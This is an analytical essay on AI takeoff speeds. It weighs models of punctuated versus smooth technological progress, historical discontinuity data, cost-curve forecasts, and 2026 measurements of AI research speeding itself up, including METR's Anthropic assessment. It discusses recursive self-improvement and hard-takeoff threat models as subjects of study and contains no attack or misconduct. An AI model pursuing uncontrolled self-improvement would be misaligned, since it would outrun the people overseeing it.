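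Part of this pattern comes from the method. M'Hamdi and Jeong tracked the best level reached so far, which can only rise or stay flat, so it moves in steps even when the underlying progress is fairly steady. A component that improved by 15 percent a year, with some noise in the catalogue data, would pass the 26 percent mark only in isolated years. They acknowledge that they would need to compare their results with a model of smooth progress to show a punctuated mechanism. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, they found a weak sign that advances become less likely as a stall goes on, but it disappeared when they allowed for slow changes in the general rate of advance. So the strongest of Yin and Wang's three regularities for forecasting has little support in calendar time.

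### Long flat starts without any large step

Some models produce a long plateau and a sudden rise without any breakthrough. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, assume that people invent new things by combining existing ones. Ten items have 1,023 possible combinations, counting each item alone, and 20 items have more than a million. Most combinations are useless, and larger ones are less likely to work. If a given combination of i items produces something new at a rate of P · α^i, then n items together produce new ones at a rate of

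P · ((1 + α)^n − 1)

Steel and colleagues give an example with 10 starting items, α = 0.01 and P = 1. The number of items becomes infinite after an average of about 242 units of time, with a standard deviation of about 12. Their formula also gives the average time to reach each finite number of items.

| Items | Time elapsed | Growth per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 147 | 1.3% |
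| 100 | 195 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 227 | 3.2% |
| 400 | 240 | 13% |

Four-fifths of the time passes before the hundredth item. On an ordinary chart, the line looks flat and then shoots up, but the acceleration is smooth in the sense that every step adds just one item. An observer who measured the growth rate carefully could see it rising long before the explosion. A hockey-stick curve alone is therefore not evidence of punctuated progress.

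The outcome is much harder to predict if inventions can also be lost. When Steel and colleagues let each item disappear at a rate of 1 percent per unit of time, which almost cancels the initial growth, 7 of 10 simulated runs exploded and 3 died out. Runs that reached about 100 items exploded soon afterwards, but before that they could either explode or die out. Steel and colleagues compare their curve with tools since the Stone Age and with world output over 2,000 years, and claim only a qualitative fit. They accept that an outside change, such as mass production, could explain the same data. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) applies a related model to the accelerating growth found in several kinds of innovation data.

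### Sudden switches between two standards

Gradual improvement can also lead to a sudden change in which technology people use. In Loch and Huberman's *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion* (1999), an old and a new technology both improve in small steps, and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. This creates two stable outcomes, in which everyone uses either the old technology or the new one.

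A simplified example shows why the switch is sudden. Suppose the old technology starts at 10 points of performance and gains 1 a year, while the new one starts at 6 and gains 2 a year. Users also get 5 points from using whatever everyone else uses. The new technology catches up in performance after 4 years, but anyone who switches at that point loses the 5 points. Switching alone is worthwhile only after 9 years. Each person who switches makes the new technology more attractive to the rest, so most users may move within months.

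In the full model, users are also unsure how well each technology performs, so chance can bring the switch forward. People may adopt the new technology before it has caught up if resistance to switching is low, or keep the old one long after it has fallen behind if resistance is high. *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (2026) describes a similar pattern, which the researchers Adner and Kapoor call the "illusion of resilience". An established technology looks safe for years because its challenger faces large barriers, then quickly loses its position once the challenger overcomes them.

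A hospital or a ministry could easily keep its old procedures through years of steady improvement in AI and then change them all at once. The switch would affect jobs abruptly, but it would not be the start of a takeoff unless it also sped up AI research.

### The case for a single threshold

Yudkowsky's argument for a threshold starts from the gap between chimpanzees and humans, which he later raised against Christiano. In *Hard Takeoff* he suggests that general intelligence may be like a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone adds the last gear. He calls this only a light suggestion, because humans and chimpanzees diverged long enough ago for evolution to have made many changes.

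Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that better brains did not become drastically harder to produce as they improved, because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Humans then invented farming, science and computers, but could never use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system could use its advances to increase its own intelligence, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history.

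A missing component could also create a threshold. An engine with every part except a crankshaft does no work, and adding the last part makes all the others useful at once. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* argues that researchers are already building pieces of a learning algorithm capable of general intelligence, and that the pieces will come together at some unknown time, after which the system could go from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in a year or two. *takes on takeoff*, a forum post, raises the related possibility that a method could fail in small systems but work in large ones. Many groups might have tried the method already, and nobody could tell in advance which of many failed ideas would succeed with more computing power.

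Hardware progress during a stall would make the jump that follows larger. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that computers had advanced much further than AI theory, so the right theory would suddenly let existing machines think at computer speed. If that theory comes ten years late, and chips become a hundred times cheaper in that time, its first users can afford a hundred times as many copies of the system.

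The nuclear pile that Yudkowsky used in his debate with Christiano comes from a real experiment. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. After each pull, the neutron count rose and levelled off. After the last one, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Each neutron was then causing an average of 1.0006 more. The growth was slow enough to control because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. If every neutron had come out immediately, the same multiplication factor would have doubled the count every tenth of a second.

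Whether anyone could control the reaction therefore depended on the time between generations. Fermi had also calculated in advance how large the pile had to be. Yudkowsky notes that nobody understands AI well enough to make such a calculation. He presents the pile as an illustration, not as evidence that AI will behave the same way.

### How well the threshold argument holds up

One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected that if people add abilities to an AI system one at a time, it will improve gradually and give years or decades of warning before it can rewrite an AI textbook. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff when he admitted that he could not calculate its course. Yudkowsky answered that one can estimate how narrow a range of paths would make an asteroid hit Earth without predicting its exact path, and that speeds comfortable for humans are likewise a narrow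 range of all possible speeds. This answer is unconvincing because AI progress doesn't start at a random speed. As the same commenter noted, people build the early systems and run the economy around them, so the process starts at human speed.

Another reply is Hanson's comparison with earlier technologies. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates it with gears, which led to steam engines and then to railways. Many earlier technologies led to others in this way, but people invented every one of them.

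Software improvements may also run out. *Why AI may not foom* points out that a program already running at 25 percent of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. This limit applies to a fixed task on fixed hardware, but it limits intelligence less, because a better AI may solve problems that the old one could not solve at any speed, and nobody knows how far today's methods are from the best ones.

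The most detailed objection is that physical experiments take time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates an agent that makes progress by testing ideas one at a time. Greater intelligence helps the agent choose better ideas but doesn't speed up the tests. Suppose one agent picks the best idea 90 percent of the time, another does so 10 percent of the time, and both otherwise choose at random. If good ideas are extremely rare, the first agent finds them nine times as fast. If a tenth of all ideas are good, it is less than five times as fast, because random choices often succeed too. Even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were 100 times faster.

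Luuk's limit depends on intelligence improving only the choice of test. A more capable researcher might also design quicker experiments, run a thousand at once, or replace some with calculations. The argument is still strong for drugs, materials and chip factories, but Luuk concedes that it is weaker for purely digital work, which includes much of AI research. The need for physical experiments is therefore more likely to delay a takeoff's wider effects than to prevent a takeoff in software.

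The hardware argument has weakened since 2008, because AI systems now use those fast computers for programming and research. Their growing contribution is also evidence against the idea that AI would do little for its own development until just before a takeoff. A narrower version of the threshold view could still be true, in which today's systems speed up research moderately but lack some ability that would let them work without people, such as judging which research directions are promising. Nobody has shown that such a missing ability exists, or that AI systems would gain it suddenly.

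### Predictions that differ from smooth acceleration

If progress repeatedly stalls and then jumps, a year without progress is normal, whereas under smooth acceleration it would be evidence that the feedback had failed. Such a year suggests that the stall will last for about as many more attempts as it has already lasted, but it doesn't show that progress has ended. Similar research areas should also come to differ widely in how much progress they have made, and another plateau should usually follow a burst. If the number of attempts matters more than the passing of time, making ten times as many attempts per year should shorten a typical stall to roughly a tenth of its length. A company that automates its research could test this by comparing the length of its stalls before and after automation.

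If there is a single threshold, progress should not plateau again after the jump until it reaches a much higher limit. Forecasts based on trends from before the jump should be far too low. If a missing component caused the stall, a new system should greatly outperform older ones that use the same computing power, and its predecessors should have shown little of the new ability.

If progress jumps because feedback crosses a threshold in strength, there should be some advance signs. In a nuclear pile where each neutron causes an average of 0.9 more, adding one neutron leads to 10 in total, counting the first. At an average of 0.99, it leads to 100, and the count takes much longer to settle. If AI research works in a similar way, a single improvement should set off longer and longer chains of further improvements as the threshold approaches. If the jump instead depends on a missing component,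 researchers may see no such change before the last piece is in place.

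## How often past technologies jumped

Yin and Wang's records show that advances cluster, but not how large they are. The research group AI Impacts spent several years measuring the size of past advances. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from building height to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

### Jumps measured in years of progress

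AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early it arrived. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and 5 years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses doublings instead of units. Jumps of at least 100 years count as "large". A researcher also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure surprising, and called the jump "robust" if it was.

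Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump of at least ten years, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes all ten, and the table shows six.

| Event | Measure | Approximate step size | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 5-fold | over 1,000 |
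| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship weight | 5-fold | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 4-fold | about 350 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per kilogram of explosive | 2,000-fold | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | 35-fold | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 3-fold | 140 |

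Most of these steps are smaller than they sound when measured in years. A fourfold gain in speed counts as 350 years of progress because ocean liners had been improving so slowly. In a fast-moving field, a large step may equal only a few years of progress. Suppose better software doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months, the estimate that Chan and colleagues used. A discovery that raised efficiency a thousandfold overnight would then equal ten doublings, or less than four years of progress. It would not count even as a ten-year jump. The study found no ten-year jumps in its two AI trends, chess and image recognition, but this is weak evidence that AI progress is smooth.

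The scale also leaves out punctuated progress in which a technology stalls and then catches up with its trend. If a field stood still for a century and then made a century's usual progress in a day, its jump would be zero years. The study therefore counts only technologies that leapt ahead of their trends.

The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years early if ships were growing linearly or exponentially. But British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for all ships, had been growing along a steepening curve with an asymptote in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Smooth acceleration can look like a series of jumps to someone who expects a constant growth rate. Ships did not follow the curve to its asymptote. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and by many measures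 nobody built a larger ship for about four decades.

### One real jump and one apparent jump

Nuclear weapons are the clearest jump in the study. Over roughly 1,100 years, the energy per kilogram of the best explosives doubled twice, from about half that of TNT to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the energy of TNT per kilogram, a further 11 doublings that would have taken over 6,000 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend. Its main explanation is that atomic nuclei hold far more energy than chemical bonds.

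Nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper. In 2014 dollars, one more nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 1946, compared with about $10,400 for a ton of TNT in 1920. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and find many small ones. Christiano made a similar argument about chimpanzees and technology. The wider sample fits this suggestion. The 16 trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, while the other 22 averaged 0.7.

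The steady cost of explosive power would have been a poor guide to the effects of the atomic bomb. The bomb let a single aircraft destroy a city because it released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives. People looking for a jump in AI likewise don't know in advance which measure will matter.

AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' progress in reducing US syphilis deaths, although many accounts credit penicillin with a steep fall in the disease after the Second World War. The largest departure from the trend was equivalent to five years of progress and came around 1940, before penicillin was widely available. By June 1942 the United States still had only enough home-produced penicillin for ten patients.

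Penicillin doesn't seem to have cured a larger share of the syphilis patients who finished treatment, either. The older drugs, based on arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90 percent of them. But the older treatment took about a year and could be toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. Penicillin took about eight days, so nearly everyone could finish. This was a great improvement, but so was the first arsenic drug, which began to replace mercury in 1910.

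### How the choice of cases affects the count

To find jumps, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on social media and offering a reward, and searched the web for graphs with abrupt rises. It then chose measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data. Its finding that 32 percent of trends had a large robust jump is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general.

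The group may also have missed some jumps, because it examined certain trends for only short periods and rejected some possible jumps when records were poor. It often found large jumps where it wasn't looking for them, which is partly why Grace came to think they were more common than she had expected, though still not very common.

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with changes in the speed of progress. Progress changed speed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and the pyramids are among the exceptions. Within about a century of the Pyramid of Djoser, Egyptians built one more than twice as tall, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

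### Forecasts from cost curves

Other research uses ordinary cost records to test how well past trends predict later ones. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested several forecasting rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and energy. They repeatedly forecast costs from the data up to some past year and compared the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, did best. A generalised version of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was close behind.

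Wright's law and Moore's law gave similar forecasts because production usually grew exponentially, but their forecasts would differ if production suddenly sped up. Take a product whose cost falls by 10 percent a year while cumulative production doubles every three years, so each doubling cuts the cost by about 27 percent. If production began to double every year, Wright's law would predict a 27 percent fall in cost each year, while Moore's law would still predict 10 percent. Nagy and colleagues had no data that could test this. Automated research would raise a similar question, because it would greatly increase the effort per year, and a trend fitted to calendar time would not reflect that increase.

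Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts usually are. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

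The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. The formula gives a 10-year forecast a value of 30 with 5 years of data and about 13 with 30 years. Actual squared errors were about twice what this simple version predicts, because shocks in one year tend to carry over into the next. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this.

"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" tested its method on 53 technologies, using 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time about as its formula for forecast errors predicts, and there was little sign of the extreme misses that frequent large jumps would cause. Trends did sometimes break, but not often or severely enough to make forecasting useless.

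The error bands are wide, though. Solar modules cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and the method gives a median forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95 percent range from about 2 cents to $1.20, roughly a factor of eight in either direction. Technologies that improve faster tend to have larger shocks. The typical yearly shock was about 16 percent for solar modules, but more than a factor of two for DNA sequencing. Adding a forecast from Wright's law does little to reduce this uncertainty, because *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two rules usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

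These samples are biased towards smooth trends. Nagy and colleagues included only products that kept the same function for at least ten years and had unbroken records. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no clear improvement. Both studies also measure cost, which producers work hard to reduce. Their results are compatible with those of AI Impacts, because the price of an established product usually follows its trend, while a new kind of product can leap ahead on some other measure.

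### Growth of the whole economy

World output has grown faster as it has become larger, and *A note on historical economic growth* points out that this could reflect either continuous acceleration or a few separate modes of growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits the second pattern to estimates that go back two million years. In Hanson's preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and is moving towards doubling every 6.3 years under industry. Each new mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before.

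Farming replaced hunting fairly sharply, perhaps because they competed for the same land and labour. The transition from farming to industry was gradual because the two helped each other, and in Hanson's model it was still under way in 2000. If the next mode of growth brought a similar speed-up, output would double every one to two weeks, but another of his models, which fits the data nearly as well, gives a range of 18 days to 4 years. The exact figures are unreliable because they are based on so few past transitions.

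*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) applies the first pattern in a model where the growth rate rises with the size of the economy and random shocks push output up or down. Fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Roodman doesn't treat this as a literal forecast. A 1960 paper fitted a similar curve to population and predicted, not entirely seriously, that the population would become infinite on November 13, 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

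Roodman's simulations show how much chance could affect the timing of takeoff. From the same starting point in 10,000 BC, one simulated history took off before 3000 BC, while others had still not taken off by AD 5000. Even if the underlying process always accelerates, the date of takeoff can be very hard to predict.

He also tested whether the model could have predicted the Industrial Revolution. When the model was fitted only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its forecasts. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after the earlier growth was added to the data. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a break even from an accelerating trend. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts.

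The Industrial Revolution looks gradual when measured over decades. The economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output grew about 3 percent a year between 1801 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley later lowered this to about 2 percent, and growth per person to about half a percent. Cotton and iron grew very quickly, but they were a small part of the economy, and earlier estimates had given them too much weight. A change that takes a century looks abrupt in a 12,000-year record, but it would have given governments at the time decades to respond.

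Electrification was also slow, in this case because factories had to be rearranged to benefit fully from it. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900. Their share passed half only around 1920. Owners at first used one large motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had driven. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines around the flow of work, which often meant waiting until the old building wore out.

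### What base rate a planner can use

Averaged over each trend's whole history, the AI Impacts data contain about one large robust jump per trend every thousand years. The recent rate is probably higher, because 11 of the 14 such jumps came after 1800. If the average trend has a century of data since then, the rate is about three per thousand years. A planner watching one measure could therefore start with a 1 to 3 percent chance of a large jump per decade, and lower it somewhat because AI Impacts chose promising cases. Someone watching 20 independent measures would have an 18 to 45 percent chance of seeing at least one jump within a decade. Most such jumps would matter little outside their own field. Though rare, large jumps account for an average of 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

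The hazard rate for the onset of a takeoff has to be estimated separately. The closest precedents are Hanson's two transitions, and the estimate depends heavily on whether one counts years or doublings of output. Two transitions in about 12,000 years suggest a chance of roughly 1 in 6,000 per year. But hunting and farming each lasted for about eight or nine doublings, and if industry had lasted for as many, the next transition would have come in 1976 or 1996.

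The technology records also contain no case in which a product did most of the research on its successor. Computers help engineers design better chips, but people have had to do much of the work. In the feedback equation, research labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software, so a base rate of jumps taken from these records could be much too low for AI.

Economic history contains a slower version of that feedback. For most of history, better technology fed more people, and more people produced more ideas. Roodman notes that this pattern has reversed in the last century or so, as living standards rose and women had fewer children. AI systems that could do research would restore the link between output and the number of researchers, and companies can copy software far faster than populations grow.

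## What measurements of AI progress show up to late 2026

If AI systems have begun to act as extra researchers, AI progress should be speeding up. Several groups now measure progress closely enough to check whether it is. Their data show a fairly clear acceleration in 2024, when AI could do very little research. The evidence for a second acceleration since late 2025 is more disputed.

### How long a task AI can complete

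The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR gives AI agents (models with tools for working on a computer) tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them too. Each agent tries every task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the agent has an even chance of success on the curve. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks hard enough to take a person two hours. The agent usually works several times faster.

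METR (2026) estimated in January that GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and that Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes in November 2025. METR had also enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The table gives the horizon's doubling time under both sets and its yearly growth under the new one.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
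| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The horizon used to double about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three. But this change is less certain than it appears in the table. All three periods end with the same models, so a later starting date mainly leaves out slower years. GPT-4's horizon hardly moved during 2023, from 3.5 minutes for the March version to 3.6 for the November one, so a trend that starts after then is bound to be steeper. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks, and the new set shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth with mostly the same models. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day doubling time since 2023, but no range for the 89-day doubling time since 2024.

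Changes from one model to the next are even harder to interpret. The measured horizon doubled in less than two months in early 2025, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The confidence intervals are 32 to 106 minutes and 74 to 201 minutes, so the real improvement could have been much smaller or much larger.

The measure is also least reliable for the newest models, where a recent acceleration would appear. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because few of its tasks are hard enough. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on the longest tasks as illegitimate. By October 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 129 days, almost the same as in January,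 but several of the newest models had no estimate.

### A step and a steeper slope

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The 90 percent interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024. A line with one bend fitted the data better than a straight line, but Epoch had not yet tried a smooth exponential curve. The result therefore showed that progress had sped up, but not whether it did so suddenly.

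Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves, from a straight line to one with a vertical asymptote, by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later results. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and a set of mathematics tests. Across these three, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another to all other models. On any single measure, however, several gradually steepening curves did about as well.

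The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a machine-learning test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not trained their models for these conditions, and adds that it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. Progress may have sped up less in work that is harder to check.

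The arrival of reasoning models looks like both a step and a change of slope. The trend lines that Epoch AI fitted in September 2026 rise by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. In September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the new line starts about 5 points above the old one. That is roughly nine months of progress at the old rate, or a jump of less than one year on AI Impacts' scale. Over the next two years, the steeper slope widened the gap by another 15 points.

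AI research by AI can't explain much of this change. In May 2024 the leading model, GPT-4o, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes, and a system that fails at most longer tasks won't speed up a laboratory's research much. Changes in how developers trained and ran models fit the timing better. Around then they began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, and to spend more computing power on each answer.

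Epoch's index also includes a near-plateau. The best public score was 126.2 in March 2023 and 126.5 almost a year later, a difference far smaller than the measurement error. METR's time horizons were flat for much of that period. From September 2024 to September 2026, by contrast, the longest gap between records was 104 days, and the largest single gain was 6 points, or about five months of progress at the newer rate.

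### Jumps that depend on the measure

All these comparisons assume that a point on the index means the same amount of progress at the bottom as at the top, just as one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property. If points became easier to gain at higher levels, steady progress would look like acceleration.

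An older dispute shows how much the choice of measure can matter. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly did much better. On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then improved sharply. If new abilities arrive this way, testing a small model gives little warning of what a larger one will do.

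In reply, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that more than 92 percent of the sudden gains in one large collection of tests occurred under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer (*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, 2023). When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the sudden improvement became gradual. The 20-step task described earlier works the same way, since a small gain in reliability on each step produces a large gain in finished tasks.

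That explains most of the jumps, though perhaps not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found some abilities that appeared only once a model's general prediction error fell below a certain level, even when they were scored on a continuous scale. An all-or-nothing score is also sometimes the useful one, because a company that wants to replace a programmer has little use for code that is 95 percent correct but doesn't run.

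### One large invention behind a gradual curve

A smooth curve can also come from a single big invention. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better methods had made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models and measured how much more computing power the models then needed. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. From other research, they estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold, for a combined gain of less than 100-fold.

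The researchers found most of the missing gain when they varied the scale of training. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, with different amounts of computing power. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. By extending this trend to the largest runs of 2023, the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

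Suppose a new design cuts the computing power that a small training run needs by a factor of two, and this factor doubles each time runs become ten times larger. After three such increases, the factor is 16. If the increases are spread over six years, efficiency improves a little every month, even though researchers made only one discovery, at the start. Gradual improvement on a chart is therefore weak evidence that research advances in small steps. This also strengthens the earlier concern that historical estimates of r are too high for a takeoff driven by software alone.

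### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is accelerating its own development comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its conclusions on 5 November. It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The blogger thezvi quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI building its own successors.

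The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also looked at data on training efficiency, computing power and staff numbers, and held about 15 interviews. It saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

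The speed-up was hard to see from released models alone. In Epoch's public index, the top score on 1 September 2026 still belonged to a model from June and was almost 3 points below the trend line. Anthropic had better models that it had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times, without including the newest of these models.

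Anthropic's computing power was already growing in the earlier period, so it could explain the doubled pace of progress only if it had since grown faster. METR is confident that an acceleration in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the effects of the different causes add together, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR stresses that the 80 percent figure is very uncertain, and it thinks other causes mattered a great deal in late 2025.

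One unusually good model could also have looked like a faster trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Claude Mythos Preview, which in April 2026 scored about 8 points higher than Anthropic's best model from two months earlier. Anthropic calculated that the slope had increased by a factor of 1.86 if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, but by a factor of 4.28 if it began one model later. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview, scored close to the old trend. So in April, a one-time jump fit the data about as well as an acceleration did. thezvi argues that the unreleased models rule out a one-time jump because they continue the faster trend.

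METR's own reservations are stronger. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended this in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but the removals leave outsiders unable to check METR's reasoning in full. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown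 calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models, and that its researchers disagreed among themselves about parts of the assessment.

The finding also surprised people who follow the subject closely. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. It seems more likely than not that Anthropic's progress has accelerated and that AI is a large part of the reason, but a precise doubling is much less certain.

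### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that it had found no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

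Both statements could be true. When r equals 1 in the feedback equation, the growth rate stays the same even as the AI workforce grows. A company in that position would owe much of its progress to AI without accelerating. Other possibilities are that DeepMind's progress sped up after October, or that Kavukcuoglu was speaking more loosely than the report.

The difference from Anthropic is just as hard to explain from outside, because neither company has published enough data. Anthropic may use AI more effectively, or its index may give more weight to the tasks on which its models improve fastest. For now, METR's finding is evidence about one company, and it would be premature to extend it to the whole industry.

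### Why AI-written code is a poor measure of progress

The most dramatic figures about automation measure how much of the work AI does. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's measured AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the measured areas was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

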